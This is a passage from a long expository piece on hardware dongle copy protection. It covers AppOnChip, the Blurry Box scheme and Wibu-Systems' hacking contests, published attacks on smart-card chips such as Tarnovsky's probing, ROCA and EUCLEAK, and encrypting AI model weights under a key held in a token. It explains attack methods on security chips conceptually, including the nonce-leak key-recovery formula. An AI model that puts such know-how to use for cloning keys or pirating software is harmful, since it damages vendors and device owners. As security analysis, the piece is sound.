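A vendor could also make the dongle harder to query. *Method, system and device for managing an execution of a program*, a Thales patent application (Liepert, 2022), proposes that a second processor, such as the one in a dongle, follow the host's path through the program. If the host departs from the correct path, the dongle can return a wrong result or none.

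That would hinder an attacker who calls one function thousands of times in a row, which the genuine program might never do. The attacker would have to run the program normally and collect answers at the program's pace, or learn which sequences of calls the dongle accepts. But a patent application does not show that Sentinel dongles work this way.

Liepert presents the idea as an alternative to an earlier patent, *Adding copy protection to a computer program*, whose method moves a program's decisions into the dongle. The host sends two encrypted values, the comparison to make, and two addresses in the program. The dongle compares the values and returns the address where the host should continue. This needs very little computing power and hides the program's structure from someone reading the code. But a single comparison is about the easiest function to guess, so the protection has to come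 from hiding many of them.

### One secret for many dongles

According to Thales' manual, AppOnChip can run protected code on a different dongle from the one that holds the customer's license, if both have the same batch code, which identifies the vendor's series of keys. All dongles with that batch code must therefore be able to decrypt the same fragments. If they do so with a shared secret, an attacker who extracted it from one chip could read every function that the vendor had protected under that batch code.

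Nobody appears to have published an independent test or a break of AppOnChip. The claims for its strength come from SafeNet and Thales, and the best experimental evidence on its main weakness comes from a simulated processor running other software.

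## Blurry Box: a published design tested by a public contest

Buyers of AppOnChip have to rely on its maker's claims about how strong it is. Blurry Box, published by Broadnax and colleagues in 2018, is unusual because its designers described how it works, offered a proof, and gave outsiders a protected program with a prize for breaking it. Unlike AppOnChip, it leaves most of the protected code on the host, where an attacker can read it after decryption. It defends against this by decrypting only part of the code in each run.

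Two research institutions in Karlsruhe, Germany, developed Blurry Box with the dongle maker Wibu-Systems. The method won them the €100,000 German IT Security Prize in October 2014, according to KIT's *German IT Security Prize Goes to Karlsruhe* (2014).

### Code that is right only some of the time

The design assumes that a hacker may be good at breaking software but doesn't understand the program's subject, such as the mathematics behind a computer algebra system (Winzenried, Müller-Quade and colleagues, 2017, *Blurry Box Encryption Scheme and Why It Matters to Industrial IoT*). A hacker who did understand it could write a competing program without attacking the protection, and no dongle could prevent that.

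To protect a program, the vendor takes these steps:

1. Divide the program into blocks and encrypt each one with its own key. Then encrypt each of those keys, together with the block's number, with a secret key stored in the dongle.
2. Make several copies of a block and change each copy so that it gives correct results for only part of the input range. These copies are called variants, and together they cover the whole range.
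3. Write a wrapper function that works out which variant suits a given input. This function runs on the dongle.
4. Add traps, which are extra encrypted blocks that the program never uses. If anyone asks the dongle to decrypt a trap, it locks itself and the license is lost.

Broadnax and colleagues suggest several ways to make variants. A developer can replace a calculation with an approximation that is accurate only over a short range, or delete an addition that barely changes the result in that range. If the program already treats some cases differently, each case can become a variant. The US patent on the method, which PatentCut (2020) reproduces, gives the example of an engine controller with separate settings for warming up, normal driving and racing.

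### The beam program in six blocks

Suppose the beam program accepts only whole lengths from 1 to 8 meters. For any two neighboring lengths, a straight line gives exactly the same loads as the real formula, 840/length − 3 × length. The vendor can therefore replace the formula with four lines and mix in two traps. In this table, *L* is the length:

| Block | Contents | Correct for lengths |
|---|---|---|
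| 1 | 308 − 31*L* | 5 and 6 |
| 2 | Trap | None |
| 3 | 1260 − 423*L* | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 225 − 18*L* | 7 and 8 |
| 5 | Trap | None |
| 6 | 490 − 73*L* | 3 and 4 |

When an engineer enters a length of 4:

1. The host sends the dongle the length and the encrypted wrapper function.
2. The dongle decrypts the function, runs it and returns the number 6. It also stores 6 as the only block it will decrypt next.
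3. The host sends the encrypted key for block 6.
4. The dongle confirms that the key belongs to block 6, decrypts it and returns it.
5. The host decrypts block 6 and calculates 490 − 73 × 4 = 198.

An attacker who copies block 6 from memory has a program that works for lengths of 3 and 4. For a length of 8, block 6 would give −94, which is obviously wrong. Block 1 would give 60 instead of 81, and someone who knows nothing about beams might not notice the error.

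### Why an attacker cannot simply decrypt every block

Without traps, an attacker could send the dongle all the encrypted keys in turn. With two traps among the six blocks, an attacker who tries them in random order has a 1 in 15 chance of getting all four variants before hitting a trap. With 20 traps among 60 blocks, the chance is about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵, and on average the attacker would get only two variants before the dongle locked.

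However, an attacker with several dongles could sacrifice one to find each trap if every copy of the program had its traps in the same places. The patent proposes delaying the reaction, for example by 3, 5 or 10 further calls, so that the attacker can't tell which block caused it.

The dongle's record of the next block is a stronger obstacle. After the wrapper function has chosen block 6, a request for any other block locks the dongle, even if that block is a genuine variant. This also prevents two computers from using one dongle at the same time, since their requests would arrive out of order. Like SmartProt's running total, the record makes sharing a dongle difficult and doesn't rely on a check in the host program that an attacker could remove.

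An attacker might also try to alter a wrapper function or send one of their own. To prevent this, the vendor attaches a message authentication code to each wrapper function and encrypted key. This is a short tag calculated from the message and a secret key, and the dongle recalculates it before acting on the message. SmartProt had relied on encryption alone to keep foreign code out of the card.

Running the wrapper function on the dongle hides which blocks are traps. It also hides the range of inputs each variant covers, so attackers can't be sure they have collected every variant.

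These defenses could hurt honest customers if a program fault triggered a trap. Winzenried and colleagues acknowledge that vendors need experience to avoid such false alarms. The program checks decrypted code for errors before running it. A customer can also restart the program after a crash, because its first call doesn't depend on what the dongle stored earlier.

### What the designers proved

The security proof rests on four assumptions:

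- The encryption is secure. An attacker cannot tell which of two messages an encrypted text contains, even after having other messages of their choice encrypted.
- The authentication code is secure. An attacker cannot produce a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing tags for many others.
- The dongle is tamper-proof, so extracting its key is hard.
- The variants are hard to guess. An attacker who has some of them cannot easily work out others.

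In what Broadnax and colleagues call a copy-and-paste attack, the attacker runs the program and saves every variant that the dongle helps to decrypt. They say they can prove that, under these assumptions, no attack obtains more variants than the best copy-and-paste attack with the same number of calls to the dongle. Their paper sketches the argument but doesn't give the full proof.

The result is a comparison and sets no minimum amount of work. In the beam program, an attacker could collect all four variants in less than a minute by entering the lengths 1, 3, 5 and 7, and this would not contradict the proof. The proof also counts variants without considering how useful each is. A copy with only the most frequently used tenth of them might satisfy many people who wanted a free program.

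Most of the doubt concerns the assumption that variants are hard to guess. The beam program falls far short of it. Block 6 gives loads of 271 for a length of 3 and 198 for a length of 4. As with a dongle that runs the formula itself, an attacker who guesses the form of the formula can work out the rest from those two loads, without needing any other variant. Winzenried and colleagues make much the same point about "Hello World", a beginner's program that prints a greeting. They consider video games, image editors and feedback control systems complex enough to protect, and note that only the critical part of a program has to be complex.

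Cryptographers have spent decades attacking standard ciphers, which is a good reason to trust the assumption about encryption. The assumption about variants depends on each program, and usually only its developer can judge it. Knowledge also comes in degrees, which weakens the argument that a knowledgeable attacker could write the program anyway. Someone who could never write an engineering program from scratch might still recognize a standard formula in it, or hire an engineer for an afternoon to fill in a few gaps. AI models that can reconstruct short functions from examples make that kind of help cheaper.

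The proof covers the scheme's design, so it would not rule out flaws in the surrounding software, like those Claroty found in CodeMeter. Winzenried and colleagues make a small exception to their case for openness, because they see value in keeping the dongle's defenses against tampering secret.

### The recording that nobody can prevent

The copy-and-paste attack works for the same reason as against any key-holding dongle: the decrypted code has to run on the host.

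One obstacle the patent describes is that the program can keep its memory encrypted and marked as inaccessible, in pages of typically 4,096 bytes. When the processor tries to use a page, the resulting error starts a routine that decrypts it, and the program encrypts it again later. An attacker who copies the whole memory at one moment therefore gets mostly encrypted data. But this only slows the attack down, because an attacker could modify the routine to save each decrypted page.

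Running the variants on the dongle would prevent the recording. Broadnax and colleagues consider this approach nearly perfect in theory but often too slow, so they use it only for the wrapper functions, which need little computation. The patent also covers a version in which the dongle runs the chosen variant, but it states that moving a program's own code into the dongle causes significant practical problems.

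Leaving the variants on the host seems to make the scheme fast enough to use. In tests with their industrial partner, Broadnax and colleagues found that communication between the host and the dongle accounted for most of the added time, and decrypting variants for little of it. The scheme didn't need significantly more dongle calls than the partner's commercial products. But they gave no times and said they still had to benchmark the scheme thoroughly.

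So the scheme has to make recording too tedious to finish. *A new encryption paradigm for a new industrial age* (Previtali, 2017), a plain-language account from Wibu-Systems, says the aim is to make the attack as a whole "unfeasible", not to stop an attacker from capturing single variants.

Whether that works depends mainly on how rare the variants are. Having many common variants helps little. Suppose a program has 1,000 blocks with 10 equally likely variants each, and every session uses one variant of each block. An attacker would need all 10,000 variants. Any given variant has a 90% chance of being absent from one session but only a 0.003% chance of being absent from all of the first 100, by which point the attacker would probably have every variant.

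Now suppose the program also has 1,000 variants that each appear in one session in 10,000. After 10,000 sessions, the attacker would still be missing about 370 of them. A pirated copy with none of these rare variants would fail in roughly one session in ten, which most businesses would find intolerable. A program with only a few rare variants would have much weaker protection, because a copy without them would hardly ever fail. A program that used all its code in every run, as an AI model typically uses most or all of its weights, would be fully exposed in the first recording.

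According to the patent, hackers don't know how people use a program, so they can't choose sensible inputs or recognize wrong results. That would make rare variants harder to find. But a pirate could get around this by recording the program while a paying customer did ordinary work with it, which would collect the variants such customers need.

### A travel game and €50,000

In 2017 Wibu-Systems invited hackers to attack a small computer game protected with Blurry Box. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, the player travelled through Germany on a limited budget, by car, train or bicycle or on foot. The player answered about ten multiple-choice questions, and correct answers increased the budget. Oliver Winzenried, the company's chief executive, said the game was not meant to look fancy and that its design allowed many variations.

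Contestants had to modify the game so that it ran without its dongle. They had three weeks from May 15 and could win €50,000, according to *50.000 Euro for hacking the Blurry Box from WIBU-Systems*, an announcement from HGI, an IT security institute in Bochum. Two professors from HGI and one from another institute judged the contest. Over 300 people took part, and each received a dongle with a valid license, so they could run the game and watch it decrypt its code.

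Nobody won the contest. Two contestants submitted solutions, which the judges found incorrect, and each received €1,000 anyway, according to Silicon Trust's *Hackers fail to crack Wibu-Systems new encryption scheme Blurry Box* (2017). Broadnax and colleagues add that no submission contained working program code.

It is not entirely clear how much of the credit belongs to Blurry Box. When Winzenried announced the contest, he said that the company would test the method before adding it to CodeMeter, its main product, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Hannover Messe*. But Wibu-Systems (2017) later wrote that the method being tested was "now integrated" with CodeMeter's anti-debugging and obfuscation. If the game also used those protections, they may have stopped some contestants from reaching the variants and traps. The contest would then have tested a product that relied partly on obscurity,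 which Blurry Box was meant to do without.

### The earlier Wibu contests

Wibu-Systems had held such contests before, and said that nobody had won those either. These are the three with published details:

| | 2001 | 2007 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | WibuKey | CodeMeter | Blurry Box |
| Task | Find the results of a protected function | Run a program without its dongle and find a hidden text | Run a game without its dongle |
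| Time allowed | 285 days | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Contestants | Over 300 | 1,092 | 315 |
| Prize | DM 10,000 (about $4,600) | €32,768 | €50,000 |
| Dongle supplied | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2001 contest was the longest but probably the least informative, because contestants had to break the protection without a dongle, which any customer would have. If the encryption was sound and the key was only in the dongle, they had almost no chance. MacTech's *Copy Protection WIBU-KEY* (2002), a company announcement, still presents the result as proof of the product's security.

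The 2007 contest was more realistic. For €32, each contestant got the protected program and a CodeMeter dongle, which stored its keys in a smart-card chip. MacTech's *Wibu-Systems competes against hackers in an international contest* (2007) says this was the first time the company had supplied the dongle to everyone. The program also had a second function that the dongle's license did not cover, so contestants could try to unlock a feature they had not paid for.

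CodeMeter combined an envelope, AxProtector, with IxProtector, which encrypts individual functions. The dongle could also disable its own license when it detected an attack. MacTech's *International proof of security* (2007) reports that this happened to many contestants and that some asked for a second activation. This suggests that locking is an obstacle for someone with one dongle, though a professional pirate could buy more.

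Several contestants, most of them in Germany and China, sent partial solutions. Wibu-Systems paid €1,000 for each and said they contained suggestions for improving the protection. It had offered up to half the prize for a partial solution, so it evidently didn't consider these close to a complete break. But they show that the protection had weak points, which the company has not described publicly. Winzenried has also mentioned a contest in 2010 without saying what it involved.

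### What three weeks on one game can show

A contest is better evidence than advertising because it gives outsiders a reason to look for mistakes. In *Company Throws Down Gauntlet for Hackers* (Prince, 2007), the security consultant Rick Fleming thought that a six-week contest should reveal any gross errors in CodeMeter. He added that a contest without a winner wouldn't mean the product was unbeatable, since breaking encryption can take months or years. His reasoning also applies to Blurry Box, though its contestants had only three weeks.

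The failure of all 315 contestants doesn't show that the program would survive attacks by more people after its release. Suppose that each contestant had an independent 0.95% chance of success. The chance that nobody won would be about 5%. But if 1,000 similar people attacked the released program, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and one success would be enough to pirate it. This calculation assumes that everyone who registered made a serious attempt. If some didn't, the contest is even weaker evidence.

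The prize may not have attracted the best attackers. Three weeks of full-time work, or about 120 hours, would be worth €12,000 at €100 an hour. A professional would have needed a 24% chance of winning to break even, and could not have known in advance whether the task was feasible. Some people attack software for fun or reputation, but they could choose a more famous target.

The choice of program made the protection harder to break in some ways and easier in others. Wibu-Systems wrote the game and chose a design with many variations, which probably made it easier to protect than an average customer's program. In the Kaunas experiment with presence checks, the attackers had written the program, which gave them the advantage. But a game about traveling through Germany requires no specialist knowledge, so contestants could play it and judge whether the results made sense. The scheme depends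 on attackers lacking that kind of knowledge, and contestants would have had much less of it with an engineering program. The game was also small, which should have made a recording easier to complete. Nobody submitted a working copy, which is therefore moderately good evidence that the protection could withstand a few weeks of attack. However, the judges' standard was strict, and a copy that worked for most journeys would not have won, even though it might have been good enough to sell.

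### After the contest

Wibu-Systems concluded that the contest had proven the technology "unbreakable", according to IndustryArena's *Wibu-Systems Blurry Box cryptography named product of the year by Electronic Products*. Broadnax and colleagues were more careful in their 2018 paper, writing that vendors could already use their techniques if the developer helped to create the variants. They said they were looking for ways to automate this work. It is the main practical obstacle, because somebody who understands the program has to decide where to divide it.

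The designers also obtained patents in Europe in September 2019, according to the European Patent Office's *Method for protecting a computer program from being influenced, and computer system* (2019), and in the United States in April 2020. No later publication seems to contain the missing benchmarks, an automatic way to create secure variants, or an independent attack on a commercial program known to use Blurry Box. A crack of a program protected with CodeMeter wouldn't by itself show that Blurry Box had been broken, because developers can use CodeMeter's ordinary encryption without Blurry Box.

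In November 2023, Wibu-Systems supplemented the published method with a new form of obfuscation in CodeMeter, applied during compilation, according to Hannover Messe's *Data masquerade fools hackers* (2023).

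## Attacks on the smart-card chip itself

The security proof for Blurry Box assumes that nobody can easily extract the dongle's key. Every dongle that holds keys or runs code depends on the same assumption. Dongle makers usually buy their chips from one of a few semiconductor companies, which also supply chips for bank cards, passports and game consoles. Most published attacks are on those products, but an attack that breaks the chip in one product can also work on the others.

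### Four ways to get at a secret

Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Copyright and DRM*, describes thirty years of attacks on smart-card chips. The most direct attack is to open the package and read the chip, either by touching its wires with fine needles while it runs or by imaging its memory under a microscope. Chip makers respond by encrypting the memory and covering the circuits with a mesh of sensor wires. The chip erases its keys if an intruder breaks a wire, but only while it has power, and a dongle without a battery has power only when it is plugged in.

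Best and Chorley had both proposed battery-powered memory for this reason, and it can work well. Anderson and his students spent about five years attacking the IBM 4758, a security module that banks used in the early 2000s, and never managed to break its hardware protection. But a later IBM module of this kind cost about $2,000, compared with about $2 for a smart card.

An attacker can also use a flash of light or a jolt in the power supply at the right moment to make the chip skip a check or miscalculate. In 2002 Anderson and a Cambridge colleague, Sergei Skorobogatov, did this with a photographer's flashgun mounted on a microscope. With the public-key method RSA, a single miscalculated signature can reveal the private key.

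A side-channel attack uses measurements taken from outside the chip and leaves its circuits intact. For example, if a lock checks a four-digit code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit, a slightly longer delay shows that another digit is right. An attacker who measures the delay needs at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. In 1998 the cryptographer Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to extract keys from power measurements, and every smart card then on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable.

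Finally, the chip's cryptographic code can contain a mistake, and an attacker who finds one may not need the chip at all.

Anderson's opinion of smart cards has changed with each edition of his book. In 2001 he knew of nothing that would stop a skilled and determined attacker. By 2007 he thought an attack might take a year and over a million dollars, and might still fail. In the latest edition he expects the cost of cloning a card to fall through the tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps into the single thousands, because microscopes have kept improving while the circuits in most security chips have stopped shrinking. Chinese laboratories charge about 30 cents per gate to reconstruct a chip's circuits, or about $30,000 for a typical smart card. The forecast is one expert's guess, though his laboratory has broken many of these chips.

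### Six months on an Infineon chip

Tarnovsky (2010) presented an attack of the first kind in *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The target was a chip from Infineon's SLE 66 family that served as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores encryption keys in a PC. Tarnovsky got past the sensor mesh with a focused ion beam workstation, which can image a chip and cut or add tiny wires. He then recorded the instructions and data, including the keys, passing between the chip's processor and its memory.

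Robertson (2010), in *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*, reports that Tarnovsky's attack took six months. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, reports about nine. Wilson also says that Tarnovsky used up many chips and needles and that microscope time cost $350 an hour. Neither article gives a total cost, but 100 hours of microscope time would cost $35,000.

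Tarnovsky spent most of the time learning how to attack the chip. According to *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* (2010), a news report reposted on a blog, he needed only six more hours to get the license key from an Xbox 360, which contained a related chip. He expected the method to work on every Infineon chip of the same design. The first break therefore made later ones much faster, but it did not reveal the keys in other chips.

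Infineon had known that such an attack was possible. One of its vice presidents told Robertson that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". That is a fair answer for laptops, since a thief has to steal each one and learns only its owner's secrets, but not for dongles. A pirate can buy a dongle legally, spend months attacking it, destroy it in the process and then sell the result to thousands of people.

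The reports name the Xbox and satellite TV equipment among the products with such chips, but no software dongle. Redmondmag's *Black Hat Engineer Cracks TPM Chip* (2010) says that companies used the chip family to secure products that required a license. Tarnovsky recorded a program as it ran inside the chip, and a code-executing dongle depends on keeping the program that runs inside it secret.

### Reading a chip's memory from pictures

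Tarnovsky later worked with Karsten Nohl of the Berlin company Security Research Labs (SRLabs) on a method that the sensor mesh does not hinder. In *Reviving smart card analysis*, they reconstructed part of a chip's circuits from microscope images, using software that recognizes standard components. This showed them how the chip decrypted its read-only memory. The designers had left the key for that memory where a microscope could read it too. They concluded that people could extract the code in read-only memory from most modern smart cards.

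Read-only memory usually contains the chip maker's software, while a dongle developer's functions go into rewritable memory. Rewritable memory was long much harder to image, because each bit is only a few hundred electrons on a tiny island of silicon. Anderson reports that Skorobogatov, Franck Courbon and Chris Woods succeeded in imaging it in 2016 with a new electron microscope. They could read 256K of memory with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. At that error rate, fewer than 1 in 300 readings would contain a mistake in a given 128-bit key.

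The attacker still has to undo any encryption of the memory, which may take longer than the imaging. But imaging threatens a code-executing dongle even when its function is hard to guess from inputs and outputs. A long function with many special cases is no harder to photograph than a short one.

### ROCA: keys that anyone could work out

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 59 to get 3,127 is easy, but recovering the primes from the product takes more work, and with primes of hundreds of digits it should be impossible in practice. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found that an Infineon software library generated primes with a particular structure that made them far easier to find. They discovered this from the statistics of many keys generated on smart cards, without opening a chip or reading its code.

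The attacker needs only the public key and rented computers. Nemec and colleagues estimated these costs:

| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost per key |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $40 to $80 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $20,000 to $40,000 |

The work divides easily among many processors, so a job that takes 141 years on one core takes about seven weeks on a thousand. The flaw affected chips made since at least 2012, and the team found about 760,000 weak keys in use. An attacker had to break each key separately.

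A pirate could have built a perfect emulator of a dongle that generated its RSA key with this library. In Aura and Gollmann's protocol, the program uses the card's public key to check its signatures, so the pirate would already have everything needed to calculate the private key. Spending $40,000 on the calculation would make sense for a very expensive program or for a key that many dongles shared, and at $80 it would cost less than one more license for most of the programs that used dongles. A dongle would have been safe from this flaw if its maker had generated the key elsewhere and loaded it into the chip.

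No dongle maker seems to have said publicly whether ROCA affected its products. Goodin (2017), in *Crippling crypto weakness opens millions of smartcards to cloning*, reported that Gemalto smart cards had a weakness of this kind. Gemalto owned Sentinel at the time, but its bank and company cards were a different product, so this is weak evidence about Sentinel keys.

### EUCLEAK: a leak that lasted 14 years

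Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found a side channel in another part of Infineon's library. It affected ECDSA, a method for digital signatures. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh random number *k*, called a nonce, and calculates

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *d* is the private key, *h* is a number derived from the message, and *r* and *s* make up the signature. (The real calculation uses remainders after division by a large fixed number.) Everyone can see *h*, *r* and *s*. Anyone who also learns *k* can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

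*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

The chip has to keep every nonce secret, but the time Infineon's code took to divide by the nonce *k* depended on *k*. Infineon had tried to disguise *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too small.

Roche tested the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a USB device for signing in to websites, which contains an Infineon SLE 78 chip. He measured the chip's electromagnetic field with a small probe placed near it. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey he used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000, though he thought the cheaper one would have been enough. After a few minutes of measurements and 24 hours of computing, he had the private key, which an attacker could use to clone the device for one account.

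The research took two years, with long breaks. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security company NCC Group then repeated it in two weeks with equipment made in its own laboratory. As with Tarnovsky's attack, most of the effort went into the original discovery.

The flaw was in every version of Infineon's library that Roche knew of, including those for the company's newest chips. STMicroelectronics, a competitor, said its certified products were safe because they do this calculation in constant time. Roche had practiced on an old card from FEITIAN, which also makes Rockey dongles. FEITIAN told him that it had updated the card years earlier and that the flaw affected none of its products.

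### What a certificate covers

The chips that Roche attacked had high ratings under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which an accredited laboratory examines a product and a government body certifies the result. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, describes how thorough the whole examination was. A separate grade, AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5, describes how strong an attacker the product should resist. Infineon (2010) announced that the SLE 78 family had reached "EAL5+ (high)". Over the next 14 years, Infineon's chips and the flawed part of the library passed about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN 4 or 5.

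If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would be about 1 in 4,600. Either the chance of finding it was much lower than 10% or, more likely, the evaluations were not independent. Later ones probably relied on earlier ones and looked for the same known attacks. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this method of division, and some cryptographers had considered it safe. ROCA also affected EAL5+ devices.

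A certificate therefore means that specialists tried the attacks they knew about on a particular version of a product. The KeyLok dongle that IOActive opened with a craft knife would probably have failed such testing, and standard testing now includes laser-induced faults. But testing cannot rule out an attack that nobody has thought of.

A certificate also covers only the parts the vendor submitted. Anderson mentions a smart card with a level 6 certificate that covered its operating system, while the chip underneath had no real defense against probing with needles. He adds that vendors can choose the laboratory and tend to choose a lenient one. A certificate for a dongle's chip doesn't cover the dongle maker's software, the driver and license service on the host, or the developer's choice of what to put inside the dongle.

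Certification can delay repairs. When Roche published his results, Infineon had a corrected library, but his company, NinjaLab, believed the corrected version had not yet passed an evaluation. A customer who insisted on a certified version would have had to keep the flawed one. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products later had to be recertified with updated software.

### The licensing dongle with the flaw

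Wibu-Systems used Infineon's library in its CmDongle, the hardware key for CodeMeter. Two companies that sell CmDongles under their own names published warnings in January 2025. Phoenix Contact's *Security Advisory for ESL Stick USB-A* (2025) warns of a "scaling hack", in which an attacker could create licenses that nobody could tell from genuine ones, both for arbitrary CmDongles and for CodeMeter's software-only licensing.

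Phoenix Contact nevertheless rated the flaw at 4.2 out of 10, partly because an attack requires physical access. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates it at 4.9 for the YubiKey. Physical access is a real obstacle to attacking a YubiKey, because the attacker has to take somebody else's device and return it unnoticed, but the attacker of a dongle may be the customer, who already has the device.

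However, a customer's dongle may not contain the key needed to forge licenses. Phoenix Contact advises particular care with the Firm Security Box, the CmDongle that a software vendor uses to issue licenses. This suggests that the key is in that box, which a pirate would have to steal or borrow, but Phoenix Contact does not say so explicitly.

Wibu-Systems reported the flaw to these companies and corrected it in version 4.52 of the dongle's firmware, which owners can install themselves. This is a good remedy if the valuable key is in the vendor's box, because the vendor wants to install the update. It would do little for a key in a customer's dongle, since a pirate could keep the old version.

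EUCLEAK reveals only ECDSA signing keys, so it would not by itself expose an AES key or the wrapper functions that Blurry Box runs on the dongle. CERT@VDE (2025), a German security center for industrial companies, published the second warning, which covers the CODESYS Key, and notes in it that customers can also store other secret data on that dongle. Neither warning mentions an attack on a real dongle, and there seems to be no public account of one.

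### One shared secret or many separate ones

The damage from breaking one dongle depends on whether others contain the same secret. Anderson writes that pay-TV cards often shared one key, so a pirate who broke one could make any number of counterfeits, whereas each bank card has its own key, so breaking one exposes one account. Tarnovsky and Nohl make the same point about a payment system that uses identical chips in its cards and terminals. The key from a card lets an attacker clone that card, but the key from a terminal may let them clone every card.

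For software, it also matters what the secret protects:

| What the secret protects | All dongles share it | Each dongle has its own |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a license | The attacker can make unlimited new dongles | The attacker can copy one dongle, and the vendor can block it online |
| Hidden code or data | The attacker can read everything the vendor protects with that secret, including later products | The attacker can read everything that dongle has a license for |

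Separate keys work well for proving that a customer has a license, at least if the program goes online sometimes. They protect hidden code much less, because every customer gets the same code. In SmartProt, for example, every customer's license contained the same key to the program's hidden sections. An attacker who broke one card could read the beam formula and write it into a version of the program that needs no card. Encrypting each customer's copy with a different key would not prevent this, since the attacker needs to decrypt only one copy.

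Separate keys can still protect the vendor's other products, which would be exposed if a whole batch of AppOnChip dongles shared a secret. With separate keys, the pirate would need a dongle with a license for each product, and might have to break into the chip again for each new release.

That protection also depends on each extraction staying expensive. In *Practical reverse engineering of ECC-based authentication device with zero knowledge*, Skorobogatov (2020) cloned Infineon's Optiga Trust B, a small chip that proves accessories are genuine. Each chip has its own private key. His first method required polishing the chip and aiming an infrared laser at it, and he damaged dozens of chips while studying how they worked. He considered one stolen key "not big deal", since a counterfeiter would realistically want thousands.

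He then found a way to switch off the chip's security without opening it or removing it from its circuit board. Reading out one chip and copying its contents to another took 0.9 seconds and left no trace. At that speed, a counterfeiter with a supply of genuine chips could make a thousand clones in 15 minutes. The Optiga Trust B has no sensor mesh and is much simpler than the SLE 78, so a good dongle should be harder to break.

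## Keeping a model's decryption key in a token

AI companies sometimes install a model on a customer's own computers, often because the customer's data isn't allowed to leave the building. Like software vendors before them, they then have to protect a product on a machine the customer controls. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. One available protection is to encrypt the weights and keep the key in a token, which can be a dongle or a larger device that does the same job.

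### From the encrypted file to the host's memory

Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 GB. A vendor who uses key wrapping would deliver it like this:

1. The vendor generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. For each customer, the vendor wraps the data key by encrypting it with a key that the customer's token holds.
3. The vendor sends the customer the encrypted weights and the wrapped key, and ships the token separately.
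4. When the program starts, it sends the wrapped key to the token. The token checks the license, unwraps the data key and returns it.
5. The host decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), which do the calculations.
6. The model runs until somebody shuts it down, without needing the token again.

Key wrapping lets the vendor encrypt the 70 GB of weights once and prepare only a short wrapped key for each new customer. The token handles only the 32-byte key, not the weights.

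The decrypted weights stay in the host's memory for as long as the model runs because, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains, the calculation needs full access to them. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers, would avoid this, but it is far too slow. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with about 100 million weights needs several minutes for a single pass. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model 700 times larger would need more than a day to produce one piece of a word.

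### Who offers it

Wibu-Systems' *AI, Machine Learning, and Python* (2024) gives the example of a device that helps doctors detect Parkinson's disease early. The manufacturer's main asset is the model file, because a competitor who copied it could build a similar device without collecting the patient data. Wibu-Systems' envelope for Python encrypts both the program and the model file. The keys are in a CmDongle, here a chip built permanently into the device, and the program can read the model file only if the right key is present.

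Thales offers much the same with Sentinel. Thales' *Protecting Model Files for Python* lists file formats from the machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch. The key can be in a dongle, but Thales also supports software and cloud keys, as Wibu-Systems does. Thales (2025) announced in January that Eyedea, which makes visual recognition software, was protecting its products with Sentinel. According to Thales, Eyedea's customers include Europol and Toyota, and Eyedea supplies the license on a dongle. So AI companies still ship dongles, although a dongle that holds the license doesn't necessarily decrypt the weights.

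For bigger installations, the token may be a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device like the IBM 4758 that banks used. Fortanix encrypts a model's weights under a key that cannot leave such a module. It releases a decryption key only to a trusted execution environment whose hardware and software it has checked. This environment is a protected area of the processors meant to hide data from the machine's owner. The module isn't enough on its own because, according to Fortanix, the weights would still be exposed in GPU memory while the model runs, and "anyone with host access can walk away with the IP". The speech company ElevenLabs uses the system to let governments, hospitals and banks run its models on their own servers.

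Google Cloud says customers can run its Gemini models in their own data centers with similar protection. Cirrascale, a company that offers such installations, says in an interview on longform.social that the model stays in memory and is never stored on a hard drive, and that the machine shuts down if it detects an intrusion. These companies evidently don't rely on a key in a token alone.

OpenAI's o3 went to a different kind of customer, a government weapons laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the model was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network that year. The laboratory is unlikely to pirate the model, and its guards and secrecy rules probably protect the weights better than a dongle would.

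Dongle makers also know about this weakness. In May 2025, Oliver Winzenried and a colleague from Wibu-Systems gave a talk on protecting AI models and other software. According to the summary in Infoshare's *Inside the Mind of Hackers*, encryption protects stored code well but running code poorly, since an attacker can copy the decrypted version from memory.

### Why the token can't hold or run the model

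The most effective earlier dongles kept the secret code inside and returned only results. A token can't do this for a large model, partly because it has too little memory. A CmDongle has 328 kB of secure memory, according to Wibu-Systems' *Licensing and Dongles* (2022), and a 70 GB model is more than 200,000 times that size. Some versions also have up to 64 GB of flash memory, but it is separate from the smart-card chip, and the host reads it like any other drive.

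The host could instead send the weights to the token piece by piece. Suppose the USB link carries 12 megabits per second. Sending all the weights would take

70,000,000,000 × 8 / 12,000,000 ≈ 46,700 seconds

or about 13 hours. If the token only decrypted them, returning them would take another 13 hours, and the host would then have them anyway. At 256 kilobits per second, the speed Maña and colleagues gave for a USB smart card in 2004, the trip would take 25 days each way.

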